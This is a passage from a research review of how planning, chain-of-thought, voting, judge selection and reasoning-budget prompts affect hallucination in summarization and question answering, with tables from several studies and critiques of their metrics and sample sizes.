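Faithfulness was 75.3% for the model that never planned and between 68.0% and 78.4% for the models trained to plan. All three models that wrote a plan before the summary scored below 75.3%. The two that scored higher did not write a plan first, so following a plan cannot explain their results. The test used only five stories, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

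The models followed their event plans, and the summaries included 92% of the points in plans made of events alone and 98% of those in plans that combined events with questions. But Grenander and colleagues found hallucinations in the plans about as often as in the summaries. The formula for plan accuracy predicts no gain in that case, because the plan is no more reliable than the model's ordinary writing.

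The plan and the summary shared a limit of 768 tokens, so a long plan could cut the summary short. Summaries written after a plan covered 37% to 43% of the main events in the stories, compared with 47% without planning. The blueprint model sometimes copied out its questions and answers as the summary.

These results conflict less with the earlier blueprint trial than they seem to. On television transcripts, writing the whole blueprint first raised LongT5's entailment score by only 0.1 points, and the large gain came from planning one sentence at a time. Grenander and colleagues tried a sentence-by-sentence version with event plans, but it scored poorly and they did not pursue it. Their trial is therefore strong evidence only about plans that cover the whole summary.

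### A nearly correct plan

In the last row of the table, Phi-3.5-mini wrote from Claude's event plans instead of its own. Its faithfulness rose from 74.1% to 84.6%, and its coverage of the main events rose from 43% to 74%.

Claude made those plans from the reference summaries, not from the stories. The summaries' writers had already read the stories, chosen the important events and put them in order. Someone who needs a summary doesn't have such a reference. The experiment therefore suggests that a nearly correct plan helps a small model, but it doesn't show that Claude could write such a plan from the story. The rating also has the same weakness as before, with only two authors and five stories.

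In a separate check of 20 of Claude's plans, about 98% of the points agreed with the reference summary. Summaries written from such plans still had errors in about 15% of their claims. According to Grenander and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini tended to follow the plan and then continue with invented material. An event plan has perhaps a dozen short points, while the reference summaries of the stories average 591 tokens, so the model has to supply many details missing from the plan.

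### Metrics that contradicted one another

Scores from AlignScore, the entailment metric, nearly reversed the human raters' ranking. Among the Phi-3.5-mini models, scores were highest for blueprints written first, which the raters found least faithful, and lowest for Claude's event plans, which they found most faithful. Blueprints written first also led to very short summaries, and short, literal sentences may be easier for an entailment metric to match to the source.

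FineSurE's scores agreed much better with the raters' scores and ranked the five most faithful settings in the same order. But FineSurE's scores here depended on key facts from the reference summaries, so they partly measured coverage, and Claude's plans came from those same references. The automatic scores also covered more stories, since people rated only five.

The metrics diverged even more on the summaries Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from a direct prompt. On the stories, these summaries had the highest AlignScore (59.8) and by far the highest FineSurE score (91.8), but the lowest QAFactEval score (1.42). Claude was also the judge in FineSurE, and Grenander and colleagues warn that models tend to favour their own output.

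On the television transcripts, writing a blueprint first scored higher than using no plan on all three faithfulness metrics. AlignScore rose from 45.3 to 49.2, QAFactEval from 1.82 to 1.88 and FineSurE from 44.0 to 55.8, while ROUGE-1 fell from 31.5 to 26.6. The researchers suspect that the very short summaries inflated the FineSurE score, and nobody rated the transcript summaries by hand. Shorter summaries could have raised all three faithfulness scores, so the agreement between them is weak evidence that blueprints improved faithfulness.

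### Plans tuned to a metric

If a metric is unreliable, a planner trained to raise it may learn the wrong thing. Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, using conversations in which a model replies to a user based on a Wikipedia passage. A good reply must be faithful to the passage and fit the conversation. An entailment model scored faithfulness, and a dialogue model scored fit by how likely the reply was as the next turn. A model can easily raise one score without the other, since copying the whole passage maximizes faithfulness and ignoring the passage can improve fit.

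Their system, PLEDGE (short for plan, edit, generate), works in three steps:

1. A T5 model writes a plan, which consists of keywords, features of the reply (such as how closely it should follow the passage) or both.
2. An editing model changes the plan, up to nine times in the trial.
3. The T5 model writes the reply from the edited plan.

The editor learned from examples whose replies scored in the top and bottom 30% on the two metrics combined, so it pushes plans towards replies that score well on those metrics.

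These are the results before and after nine edits. The automatic score is on a scale where a copy of the passage gets 1, and the combined scores are low if either faithfulness or fit is low:

| Plan | Automatic faithfulness | Human-rated faithfulness | Automatic combined score | Human combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.60 → 0.66 | 87.3% → 86.7% | 0.46 → 0.48 | 0.82 → 0.81 |
| Features | 0.54 → 0.80 | 83.0% → 87.0% | 0.47 → 0.49 | 0.79 → 0.79 |
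| Both | 0.52 → 0.65 | 83.7% → 81.3% | 0.46 → 0.48 | 0.79 → 0.78 |

Editing raised every automatic score in the table, but the human combined score fell slightly for two kinds of plan and did not change for the third. With feature plans, raters found the edited replies more faithful but less well suited to the conversation. The human ratings covered only 100 examples, with a standard error of about two points for faithfulness, so the individual changes are uncertain. The contrast with the automatic scores is clearer, especially for feature plans, where an automatic score rose by 0.26 and human-rated faithfulness rose by four percentage points.

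In an example from Chawla and colleagues, the model first replied that it wasn't sure, but that iguanas "can range in length including their tail". After editing, the reply was "yes they can range in length including their tail". The edited reply is shorter and blander, and the dialogue model used for scoring gives such replies higher scores. The edit also turned a hedged claim into a confident one.

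The baseline was the same T5 model trained to reply without a plan. Raters found 88.0% of its replies faithful, compared with 87.3% for unedited keyword plans, the best of the planned versions overall. Human replies scored 0.19 for faithfulness on the automatic metric, well below nearly all of the models, which suggests that the metric penalizes ordinary features of human conversation.

### Plans that a prompt asks for

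Few studies test plans produced by prompting alone, and their results are mostly weak or negative. Grenander and colleagues tried 16 summarization prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best was a direct request for a summary of up to 512 words. They report in a footnote that prompts asking Claude to plan and then summarize worked worse, but they give no scores for them.

Liu and colleagues also tested a setup in which only the planner was trained for the task. It wrote questions, which an ordinary Mistral 7B used as instructions for the summary. The plan raised VeriScore slightly, from 0.43 to 0.46 on SciNews, from 0.39 to 0.42 on eLife and from 0.41 to 0.48 on PLOS. Showing the model one example summary instead helped about as much, with scores of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.44. Training Mistral 7B on the summaries without any plan raised the scores much further, to between 0.56 and 0.58.

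A prompt can also supply the questions. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Zero-shot Lay Summarisation in Biomedicine and Beyond* (2025) describes a two-stage method that uses the questions the journal eLife gives its authors for writing a public summary. The model answers the questions from the paper and then writes the summary from its answers, much as SumCoT does for news. Models judged the summaries by preference, which doesn't measure how many claims lack support.

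Some prompts described as planning mainly control length. In *Plan-and-Write*, Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) had six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, summarize Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders in a set number of words. In the main prompt, the model numbers each word of a draft and then rewrites the draft as a paragraph. A model judge scored these summaries 0.96 for faithfulness, compared with 0.95 and 0.93 for summaries from two direct prompts. A difference of 0.01 on a single document is almost no evidence about hallucination.

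Another prompt in the same trial is closer to plan-then-write, because the model has to outline the main information before drafting. It scored 0.94 for faithfulness and 0.87 for factual accuracy against the letter. That accuracy score was the lowest of the four, and both direct prompts scored 0.91. However, the prompt also included an instruction to add "clarifying context where needed to reach target length", which invites unsupported additions, so the outline may not have caused the lower accuracy.

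In the 2026 trial, GPT-5.4 and other recent models listed a source's main claims before summarizing it, which is close to planning. The gain in faithfulness was small enough to be due to chance. When Yuan and Zhang compared prompts across eight datasets, GPT-4.1 did worse with a plan-then-write prompt than with a direct one, averaging a SummaC score of 29.5 instead of 34.1.

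## Side-by-side comparisons of prompts across datasets

Most trials of reasoning, voting or planning compare one new method with one or two baselines. The trials use different documents, prompts, models and metrics, so a gain in one is a poor guide to how the method would have done in another. A side-by-side comparison runs many methods on the same documents and scores them the same way. Yuan and Zhang ran a large comparison for summarization, the same one in which plan-then-write lowered GPT-4.1's average SummaC score.

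### Eight strategies on eight kinds of source

Yuan and Zhang took 100 documents from each of eight datasets. Four have short sources: CNN and Daily Mail articles, chat conversations, Reddit posts and WikiHow instructions. Three have long ones: scientific papers, groups of news articles and novels. The eighth consists of tables from scientific papers. They ran GPT-4.1, an ordinary chat model, with a direct prompt and eight other strategies. They also tested the reasoning models o1, o3 and GPT-5.

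The direct prompt is a request for a concise and accurate summary that keeps all essential facts and adds nothing that is not in the text. It is a much stronger baseline than the prompt SumCoT was compared with, "Summarize the above article".

The chain-of-thought prompt contains the same instructions plus guidance that depends on the type of document. For news, the guidance is to identify the important entities, dates, events and outcome, much as in SumCoT, but to do this "internally" and print only the summary. GPT-4.1 has no hidden reasoning stage, so it wrote no reasoning before its summaries. The results therefore show the effect of extra guidance and are weak evidence about chain of thought in the usual sense.

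Plan-then-write uses two prompts. With the first, the model names the type of document, the goal, the audience, a style, three to five categories of information to cover and a suitable length. With the second, it writes the summary from the document and this plan. For the Lisbon museum, the categories might be the closure, its cause, the cost and the outlook. Such a plan contains no facts, so it can't introduce a false one, but it also doesn't stop the model from adding the burst pipe. A category called "cause" might even encourage the model to supply one.

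Yuan and Zhang use the term "self-consistency" for judge selection. The model writes three drafts with the direct prompt. A judge then scores each draft, weighting faithfulness and coverage at 35% each and coherence and concision at 15% each, and returns the highest-scoring draft unchanged.

The other five strategies work as follows:

- citing up to three source sentences for every sentence of the summary
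- splitting the document into chunks, summarizing each and merging the results
- writing and answering four to eight questions before summarizing
- scoring and revising a draft until it gets full marks and needs no more changes
- copying out the most important sentences and then summarizing with their help

### Results with and without examples

Yuan and Zhang ran every method twice, once without examples in the prompt and once with two. They measured similarity to the reference summaries with the average of three ROUGE scores and with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words and so gives credit for paraphrases. For faithfulness, they used SummaC and AlignScore. These are averages over the eight datasets, first without examples and then with two:

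| Method | ROUGE | SummaC | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 19.2 → 21.6 | 34.1 → 35.3 | 72.2 → 57.6 |
| Chain of thought | 17.6 → 21.4 or 22.0 | 33.0 → 33.0 | 60.9 → 60.9 |
| Judge selection | 19.9 → 21.0 | 31.0 → 31.4 | 60.0 → 58.2 |
| Revising a draft | 19.8 → 21.6 | 31.7 → 31.1 | 60.1 → 59.5 |
| Plan-then-write | 16.8 → 18.0 | 29.5 → 29.9 | 60.3 → 60.6 |
| GPT-5 | 17.0 → 18.4 | 34.5 → 35.9 | 72.9 → 70.0 |

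Without examples, three of the eight strategies had higher ROUGE scores than the direct prompt: judge selection, revising a draft and copying out important sentences. The largest gain was less than 0.7 points. With two examples, all three scored below the direct prompt, though revising a draft was only slightly lower. Chain of thought also scored about the same as the direct prompt, but its exact position is unclear because Yuan and Zhang's tables give two different averages for it.

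The examples probably help the direct prompt because they show the model the length and style of the reference summaries. Some of the more elaborate strategies had an advantage only when the model lacked this information. The same reversal does not appear in BERTScore, where most of the strategies still scored slightly above the direct prompt with two examples.

When the prompts contained examples, plan-then-write had a lower ROUGE score than the direct prompt on every dataset. Length may explain part of the gap. Without examples, the planned summaries averaged 40% of the length of their sources, compared with 29% for the direct prompt and 38% for chain of thought. On the scientific tables, the planned summaries were on average longer than the tables.

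The SummaC scores with two examples show how much the ranking depends on the dataset:

| Source | Direct prompt | Chain of thought | Judge selection | Plan-then-write | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 35.6 | 30.9 | 29.4 | 26.7 | 32.7 |
| Chat conversations | 29.0 | 27.4 | 25.1 | 24.3 | 29.6 |
| Reddit posts | 32.2 | 27.5 | 25.3 | 24.3 | 34.4 |
| WikiHow instructions | 38.4 | 34.1 | 32.5 | 31.0 | 39.1 |
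| Scientific papers | 43.4 | 40.5 | 40.7 | 39.1 | 45.9 |
| Groups of news articles | 37.0 | 37.1 | 35.4 | 33.0 | 38.5 |
| Novels | 39.0 | 38.3 | 38.4 | 37.0 | 40.7 |
| Scientific tables | 27.6 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 23.5 | 26.5 |

The direct prompt beat judge selection and plan-then-write on all eight datasets, and chain of thought on six. GPT-5 scored highest on six datasets. Yuan and Zhang also combined the ranks from SummaC and AlignScore to find the most faithful method for each dataset. Chain of thought ranked first on WikiHow and the scientific tables when the prompt included two examples, but on no dataset without examples. Plan-then-write was never the best method for faithfulness or similarity to the references, with or without examples.

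### Problems with the automatic faithfulness scores

The direct prompt does well on AlignScore only when it includes no examples. With two examples, it ranked last of the nine prompts for GPT-4.1 on AlignScore but first on SummaC. Both are entailment metrics, so a disagreement this large casts doubt on both rankings.

Some of the scores are implausible. Judge selection returns an unchanged draft from the direct prompt, so its summaries should be about as faithful as the direct prompt's. Yet on CNN and Daily Mail articles, with no examples in the prompt, the direct prompt scored 83.5 on AlignScore, judge selection 6.4 and plan-then-write 10.9. Leaving out this dataset shrinks judge selection's average deficit from 12.2 points to 2.9 and plan-then-write's from 11.9 to 3.2.

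All 16 chain-of-thought scores (two metrics on eight datasets) are identical to two decimal places with and without examples, so one set is almost certainly a copy of the other. They look more like scores from the runs with examples. On novels without examples, chain of thought, two other strategies and o1 had SummaC scores between 38 and 40, while the other eight systems scored between 22 and 28. With two examples, all twelve scored between 34 and 41. This pattern would appear if results from two different set-ups had ended up in the same table. If so, the figures without examples can't show whether chain of thought made GPT-4.1 more or less faithful. Comparisons among the direct prompt, judge selection and plan-then-write are safer because all three belong to the lower-scoring group.

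### The apparent trade-off between quality and faithfulness

Yuan and Zhang report that methods with better summaries, measured by similarity to the references, tended to be less faithful, with a correlation of −0.685 across the twelve systems. Correlating their published average BERTScore and AlignScore values for prompts without examples gives the same figure.

Other pairs of metrics are much more weakly correlated. From the same averages, the correlation is −0.41 for ROUGE and AlignScore, −0.35 for BERTScore and SummaC, and +0.11 for ROUGE and SummaC. The sample is also very small. Twelve independent systems would give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.9 to −0.2 around the −0.685 correlation, and these twelve are not independent, because nine are the same model with different prompts.

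Most of the correlation comes from the difference between GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models. The three reasoning models had the lowest BERTScores of the twelve setups and fairly high AlignScores. Among the nine GPT-4.1 prompts, the correlation is only −0.28. The reasoning models differ from GPT-4.1 in their training and writing style, so their results don't show that a prompt which improves quality makes the same model less faithful.

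Copying from the source could also affect both kinds of score. In a separate analysis by type of method, Yuan and Zhang found that summaries that copied less of the source's wording had lower ROUGE and SummaC scores. Quality and faithfulness moved in the same direction in that analysis, except for the reasoning models.

In a small pilot study, changing the prompt raised similarity scores but gave no evidence of fewer hallucinations. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, had six models summarize the abstracts of eight papers on yeast with seven prompts. They scored each summary by its similarity to the abstract, using six measures such as ROUGE and BERTScore. The average score was 0.545 for a prompt containing only "Summarise:" and the abstract. It rose to 0.632 when the prompt repeated the two sentences closest in meaning to "result",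 "method" and "conclusion", and to 0.680 when it repeated two other sentences chosen at random.

Random repetition gives a model no new information about what is important or true, so the scores probably rose because the models copied more. They had plenty of room to copy, since summaries could be up to 300 tokens long, about the length of the longest abstract. Nobody checked the summaries for unsupported claims.

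### A condition lost in the middle

One of Yuan and Zhang's examples suggests why similarity to a reference and faithfulness can diverge. When GPT-4.1 summarized, chunk by chunk, a WikiHow article on cutting vegetables into thin sticks (juliennes), the summary omitted the exception that raw pieces can be longer than two to three inches.

The merging prompt in the splitting method contains the partial summaries and a few supporting facts for each chunk, but not the article. If a partial summary and its supporting facts leave out the words about cooking, the model cannot recover them, and "two to three inches" looks like a rule for all pieces. The same could happen in the museum story if the museum's closure appeared in one chunk and the detail that only the east wing was affected appeared in another.

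The human reference contains the same mistake. It includes the instruction to chop the vegetable into chunks two to three inches long but doesn't mention raw pieces. Repeating this error therefore makes a summary more similar to the reference, while including the exception does not. GPT-5 kept the exception, but in a bulleted list that looks very different from the reference.

Copying out important sentences first caused an omission instead. The summary includes the detail that longer pieces are acceptable but leaves out the step of stacking the slices and cutting them into sticks, which is the point of the technique.

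### What people thought of the summaries

People rated summaries from five of the twelve systems on a scale from 1 to 5, using the scientific papers, scientific tables and WikiHow articles. The table compares their average ratings with the faithfulness scores from G-Eval, the model judge, which cover all eight datasets:

| System | Faithfulness, G-Eval | Faithfulness, people | Completeness, people | Conciseness, people |
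|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 4.97 | 4.22 | 3.82 | 4.03 |
| Judge selection | 4.99 | 4.27 | 3.72 | 4.20 |
| Splitting into chunks | 4.98 | 4.22 | 3.83 | 3.77 |
| Copying out sentences first | 4.99 | 3.98 | 2.77 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5 | 4.96 | 4.42 | 4.48 | 3.17 |

G-Eval gave all five systems nearly full marks for faithfulness, between 4.96 and 4.99, while people gave them between 3.98 and 4.42. People rated GPT-5 the most faithful and the system that copied out sentences the least faithful, but G-Eval scored GPT-5 lowest and the copying system joint highest.

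A judge this generous would be of little use for selecting faithful drafts, because if it gives all three the same faithfulness score, coverage, coherence and concision determine the choice. The human ratings fit this explanation. Compared with the direct prompt, judge selection produced more concise summaries that were slightly less complete and hardly more faithful. The ratings do not confirm the drop in faithfulness indicated by SummaC and AlignScore.

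The averages hide differences between datasets. On WikiHow, where conditions like the one about raw vegetables matter, people rated the direct prompt 4.60 for faithfulness and splitting only 4.15, the lowest rating of the five. On the scientific tables, splitting scored higher, at 4.30 compared with 3.90 for the direct prompt. Tables may be easier to split safely because each row often makes sense by itself.

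Nobody rated summaries from the chain-of-thought or plan-then-write prompts. The evidence against them in this comparison is therefore entirely automatic.

No one rated the revised drafts either. In the 2026 trial by Liu and colleagues, revising a draft did about as well as claim-listing on faithfulness, but slightly worse on informativeness and conciseness. Human summaries won 69% of comparisons on informativeness when the models revised their drafts, against 66% with claim-listing. On conciseness, they won 56% and 54%.

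### Closed-book comparisons: an early study with a small model

The remaining comparisons use closed-book tasks, apart from a few methods that look up information. They measure factuality, not faithfulness to a source.

Barkley and van der Merwe (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Prompting and External Tools in Hallucination Rates*, tested a compressed version of Llama 3 8B. The model is now mainly of historical interest, but they compared many methods under the same conditions. They used GSM8K, 1,000 TriviaQA questions and about 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. They ran each method three times at each of three settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

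On GSM8K, these were the average shares of correct answers:

| Method | Model calls | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 1 | 78.1% | 75.4% |
| Chain of thought | 1 | 75.2% | 71.1% |
| Vote over direct answers | 5 | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Vote over chains of thought | 5 | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Judge selection over chains of thought | 6 | 79.2% | 75.9% |

Chain of thought did worse than the direct prompt, which is surprising for school mathematics. The direct prompt allowed the model to reason but didn't require it, while the chain-of-thought prompt required steps in a fixed format that a program could read. Barkley and van der Merwe suspect that this formatting made the task harder.

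Voting performed best on GSM8K. Its gain over the direct prompt looks largest at a temperature of 0.8, where it was 9.5 points, but the direct prompt performed worst at that temperature. Compared with the direct prompt's best result, at 0.2, the gain was 6.8 points.

The last row of the table is the researchers' version of Tree of Thoughts, in which the model samples five chains of thought and picks the one with the best reasoning. Voting used the same kind of samples and was 6.6 points more accurate than the model's own pick at the higher temperature, so this small model was better at producing right answers repeatedly than at recognizing them.

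On TriviaQA, voting made almost no difference, scoring 61.6% to 61.9% compared with 60.0% to 61.7% for the direct prompt. The model's five answers to a question were usually all right or all wrong, so the majority answer seldom differed from a single answer. The same was true on MMLU, where voting scored at most one point higher than the direct prompt and sometimes slightly lower. Barkley and van der Merwe suggest checking how often at least one of several samples is right before using voting. If that share hardly rises as samples are added, voting is unlikely to help much.

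Declining to answer when the samples disagreed gave the highest accuracy on TriviaQA. At a temperature of 0.8, the model answered 571 of the 1,000 questions and got 82.5% of those right. Wrong answers fell from about 400 to 100 and correct ones from about 600 to 471, so the model lost fewer than half as many correct answers as wrong ones. Altinisik and colleagues found a much worse trade-off for Llama 3.1 8B on the same dataset.

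A short form of Chain-of-Verification did worse than comparing samples, though both used the same number of calls. In the short form, the model answered a question, checked its answer with one verification question and declined to answer if the two conflicted. At a temperature of 0.2, this gave 484 correct and 214 wrong answers. Comparing samples at a temperature of 0.5 gave 511 correct and 139 wrong answers.

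On MMLU, a version of the verification method had the highest accuracy, 76.3%, but answered only 647 questions. Comparing samples reached 76.0% with 766 questions answered. Having two copies of the model debate produced the highest number of correct answers. Having the model criticize and revise its answer scored 2.6 to 5.3 points lower than the direct prompt at every temperature.

Looking up information produced more correct answers than any prompt alone. Adding web search results to the prompt raised the number of correct TriviaQA answers from 617 to 676 with a single model call. That method is not closed-book, though, because the search results are a source.

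### Closed-book comparisons: the baselines in HaluSearch

HaluSearch is a method in which the model searches among many possible answers, one sentence at a time. To test it, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Think More, Hallucinate Less*, ran several simpler methods on three English and three Chinese sets of questions. GPT-4 compared every answer with the correct one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B and then for Qwen2 7B:

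| Question set | Direct | Chain of thought | Most consistent of 20 | GPT-4's choice of 20 | HaluSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | 35.6 / 34.0 | 36.8 / 35.6 | 35.0 / 37.2 | 37.8 / 39.0 | 45.4 / 43.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 24.5 / 26.5 | 33.5 / 38.0 | 39.0 / 36.0 | 43.5 / 37.5 | 47.5 / 45.1 |
| SimpleQA | 3.0 / 5.5 | 4.0 / 4.5 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 5.5 / 6.0 | 8.5 / 12.5 |
| HalluQA (Chinese) | 8.3 / 32.0 | 6.8 / 33.5 | 8.3 / 32.5 | 12.6 / 35.4 | 16.5 / 43.7 |
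| Chinese SimpleQA | 15.5 / 28.5 | 19.5 / 29.0 | 21.0 / 30.5 | 29.0 / 35.0 | 30.5 / 36.0 |
| ChineseFactEval | 29.6 / 56.0 | 32.0 / 54.4 | 36.0 / 59.2 | 35.6 / 64.0 | 40.8 / 70.4 |

Here chain of thought meant adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. It raised accuracy in nine of the twelve comparisons, but only the gains on TruthfulQA, of 9 and 11.5 points, were large. Without that dataset, the average gain was 1.4 points for Llama and 0.2 for Qwen. TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions, so a model may already have the knowledge it needs and answer better when it reasons first. SimpleQA covers obscure facts, which a model can't work out if it doesn't know them.

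In the HaluSearch trial, choosing the most consistent of 20 answers beat chain of thought in eight of the twelve comparisons. Having GPT-4 choose from 20 answers beat choosing the most consistent one in ten. On GSM8K, voting beat judge selection, but there Llama 3 8B was judging its own answers, while in the HaluSearch trial a much stronger model was judging a weaker one's. GPT-4 can often answer the questions correctly itself, so its choices add outside knowledge. It also graded the final answers, which could favour any method that uses it as a judge.

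Revising an answer after feedback was unreliable here too, lowering Llama's accuracy on HaluEval-QA from 35.6% to 28.2% and Qwen's on the Chinese HalluQA from 32.0% to 26.2%. Small models seem to be bad at revising their own answers, though the 2026 trial found no such harm for recent large models that could check a draft against its source.

HaluSearch performed best on every dataset, but used far more computation. In each round, the model proposes ten next sentences and completes the answer five times from each one. GPT-4 scores these 50 answers, and the search continues from the most promising sentences for up to 20 rounds. One question can therefore require up to 1,000 completed answers, compared with 20 for the other sampling methods. Cheng and colleagues did not test voting or GPT-4's choice with 1,000 samples.

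The search does not depend entirely on GPT-4. With a judge trained from its own base model, Llama still scored 42.6% on HaluEval-QA and 45.5% on TruthfulQA. However, GPT-4 had generated the judge's training scores with access to the correct answers, and the training questions came from those two datasets.

### Chain of thought combined with retrieval

A third comparison includes methods that combine chain of thought with retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. In *Improving the Reliability of LLMs*, Kumar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-R1 on 500 examples from each of three datasets. Only the retrieval methods gave the models a source to consult; the baseline and plain chain-of-thought prompts did not.

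On HaluEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a hallucination rate of 11% when it combined retrieval with chain of thought, the lowest in the study. Self-verification, in which the model checks its own answer, did about as well. It was the most accurate method on the other two datasets, with about 90% accuracy on FEVER, where the model labels a claim as supported or refuted by evidence, and about 80% on TruthfulQA. All the methods beat the baseline.

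These results are much weaker than they look because the self-verification prompt included the correct answer from the dataset. The model only had to compare two texts, and a user with a real question would not have the correct answer to put in the prompt.

The test of voting has a similar flaw. The researchers sampled nine answers to each question, compared each answer with the correct one, and counted the question as a success if more than half were close enough. This only measures how often the model is right on most attempts, whereas voting normally selects an answer without knowing which is right.

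Two answers counted as "close enough" if the similarity between their numerical representations was above 0.5. By that standard, "The wing reopens in December" would probably match "The wing reopens in September", because only the month differs.

The 11% figure doesn't depend on showing the model the correct answer, but the retrieval was unusually easy. Each HaluEval question comes with a passage that supports the correct answer, and Kumar and colleagues gave the model that passage. The result shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo could usually answer from a relevant text, but a real search may return the wrong text or none at all.

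### Chance, choice of models and computation

Many of the differences in these comparisons are small enough to be noise. Yuan and Zhang report a single run of each method on 100 documents per dataset, with no margins of error. Barkley and van der Merwe repeated each run three times but did no significance tests, because three runs would have given the tests little power. Their direct prompt scored 66.7%, 65.7% and 66.6% on MMLU at the three temperatures, a spread as large as any gain from voting on that test. In the main HaluSearch comparison, every SimpleQA score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions. Llama's increase from 3% to 6% would then mean six more correct answers.

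The choice of models also limits the conclusions. Yuan and Zhang's main comparison uses only OpenAI models. The closed-book studies rely mostly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which often lack the knowledge to answer and evaluate their own answers poorly. A method that fails with these models could work with a stronger one, and a gain could disappear with a model whose direct answers are usually right.

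Computation is the hardest difference to remove when comparing prompts. In Yuan and Zhang's comparison, the direct prompt calls the model once, plan-then-write twice, question-answering three times and judge selection four times. If a method with more calls wins, the extra computation may be the reason. Plan-then-write lost despite its extra call, so too little computation can't explain its result, but the prompts also differ in their wording and in the length of summary they encourage. Yuan and Zhang partly avoided these problems in a smaller set of runs that kept the model and prompt the same and changed only how much the model reasoned.

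## Experiments that vary how much one model reasons

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 differ in more than how much they reason, so comparing their summaries can't show the effect of reasoning alone. Many recent models have a setting that turns reasoning on or off, or limits its length. Changing only this setting leaves the model's learned weights, and so its knowledge, the same. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) therefore makes its comparison using Claude and Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning. It leaves OLMo 3.1 out of that comparison because the reasoning and ordinary versions have different weights.

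Turning on this setting is different from adding a chain-of-thought prompt. The setting controls reasoning that the model learned to do in training. According to *HyperThink* (2026), this reasoning is usually much longer than the answer that follows. Even with the setting off, a model may still reason by writing out steps in its answer. Results from these experiments may not apply to adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt for an ordinary chat model.

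Turning a model's reasoning off can change the prompt as well as the amount of reasoning. In Qwen3, for example, it adds an empty reasoning block after the question (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*). *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which the model always reasons in the same format but a program cuts the reasoning off after a set number of tokens. Because a cut can leave a thought unfinished, the study also groups uncut answers by the length of their reasoning.

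A higher token limit doesn't guarantee more reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens through an online service that gives access to several models. The service converted all three limits to the same effort level for GPT-5.1, which used 116 to 118 tokens each time. Claude averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens. Equally good answers from GPT-5.1 at all three limits would therefore have revealed nothing about longer reasoning.

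### Summaries from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash

Yuan and Zhang varied GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high when it summarized WikiHow articles, scientific papers and scientific tables. As effort increased, AlignScore fell, SummaC fell less steeply, and ROUGE and BERTScore stayed about the same. They conclude that a model can "over-think" a source, adding to it when it should be compressing it. However, in their main comparison, people rated GPT-5 at medium effort the most faithful of five systems.

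They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the direct prompt with thinking budgets of 0, 256 and 1,024 tokens. The results were less consistent:

| Source | Metric | 0 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | AlignScore | 0.492 | 0.616 | 0.528 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | SummaC | 0.322 | 0.328 | 0.318 |
| Scientific papers | AlignScore | 0.878 | 0.976 | 0.747 |
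| Scientific papers | SummaC | 0.483 | 0.476 | 0.532 |
| Scientific tables | AlignScore | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Scientific tables | SummaC | 0.307 | 0.294 | 0.296 |

On the scientific papers, the two metrics rank the budgets in opposite orders, with the largest budget last on AlignScore and first on SummaC. The summaries can't have become both more and less faithful, so at least one metric's scores must have changed for some other reason. ROUGE fell from 0.228 to 0.195 at the largest budget, which suggests that the length or wording of the summaries changed.

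AlignScore fell by 0.23 between the two larger budgets, which is too much for the choice of papers to explain. With 100 papers and scores between 0 and 1, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.05. SummaC's rise of 0.06 could be chance. But AlignScore was also erratic on these papers in the main comparison. When Yuan and Zhang added two examples to the direct prompt, GPT-4.1's score fell from 56.3 to 26.1 (out of 100). A large change in AlignScore is therefore weak evidence of a large change in faithfulness.

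The GPT-5 result is somewhat stronger because both metrics moved in the same direction. It still depends on a single run and on two entailment metrics that can give high scores to copied text. The Gemini runs don't confirm a steady decline, since AlignScore was highest with the middle budget on all three datasets.

### Reading a description and predicting what happens next

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) avoids unreliable metrics by using artificial worlds in which a program tracks every fact. In one type of world, an agent moves on a grid through rooms that contain keys, locked doors, fires and rising water. The tested model answers short questions, using a description of what the agent has seen as its source. An answer that contradicts the world counts as a hallucination.

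Some questions ask what is visible, such as the number of blue balls in a room. Others ask about causes and consequences, such as which tiles the agent will still be able to cross after the water has risen. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers with thinking off and then at the medium setting:

| Model | Visible facts | Memory of earlier scenes | Causes and consequences | All questions |
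|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 → 1.1 | 5.0 → 6.2 | 19.7 → 24.0 | 7.2 → 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7 → 1.7 | 3.8 → 3.8 | 20.1 → 25.2 | 5.9 → 6.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 5.2 → 5.9 | 24.5 → 25.3 | 4.8 → 5.0 |

Thinking cut the two Claude models' errors about visible facts by more than half but raised their errors about causes and consequences by four to five percentage points. It made little difference to GPT-5.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can find a visible fact by rereading carefully, while predicting events gives the model more chances to invent a plausible intermediate state and then rely on it.

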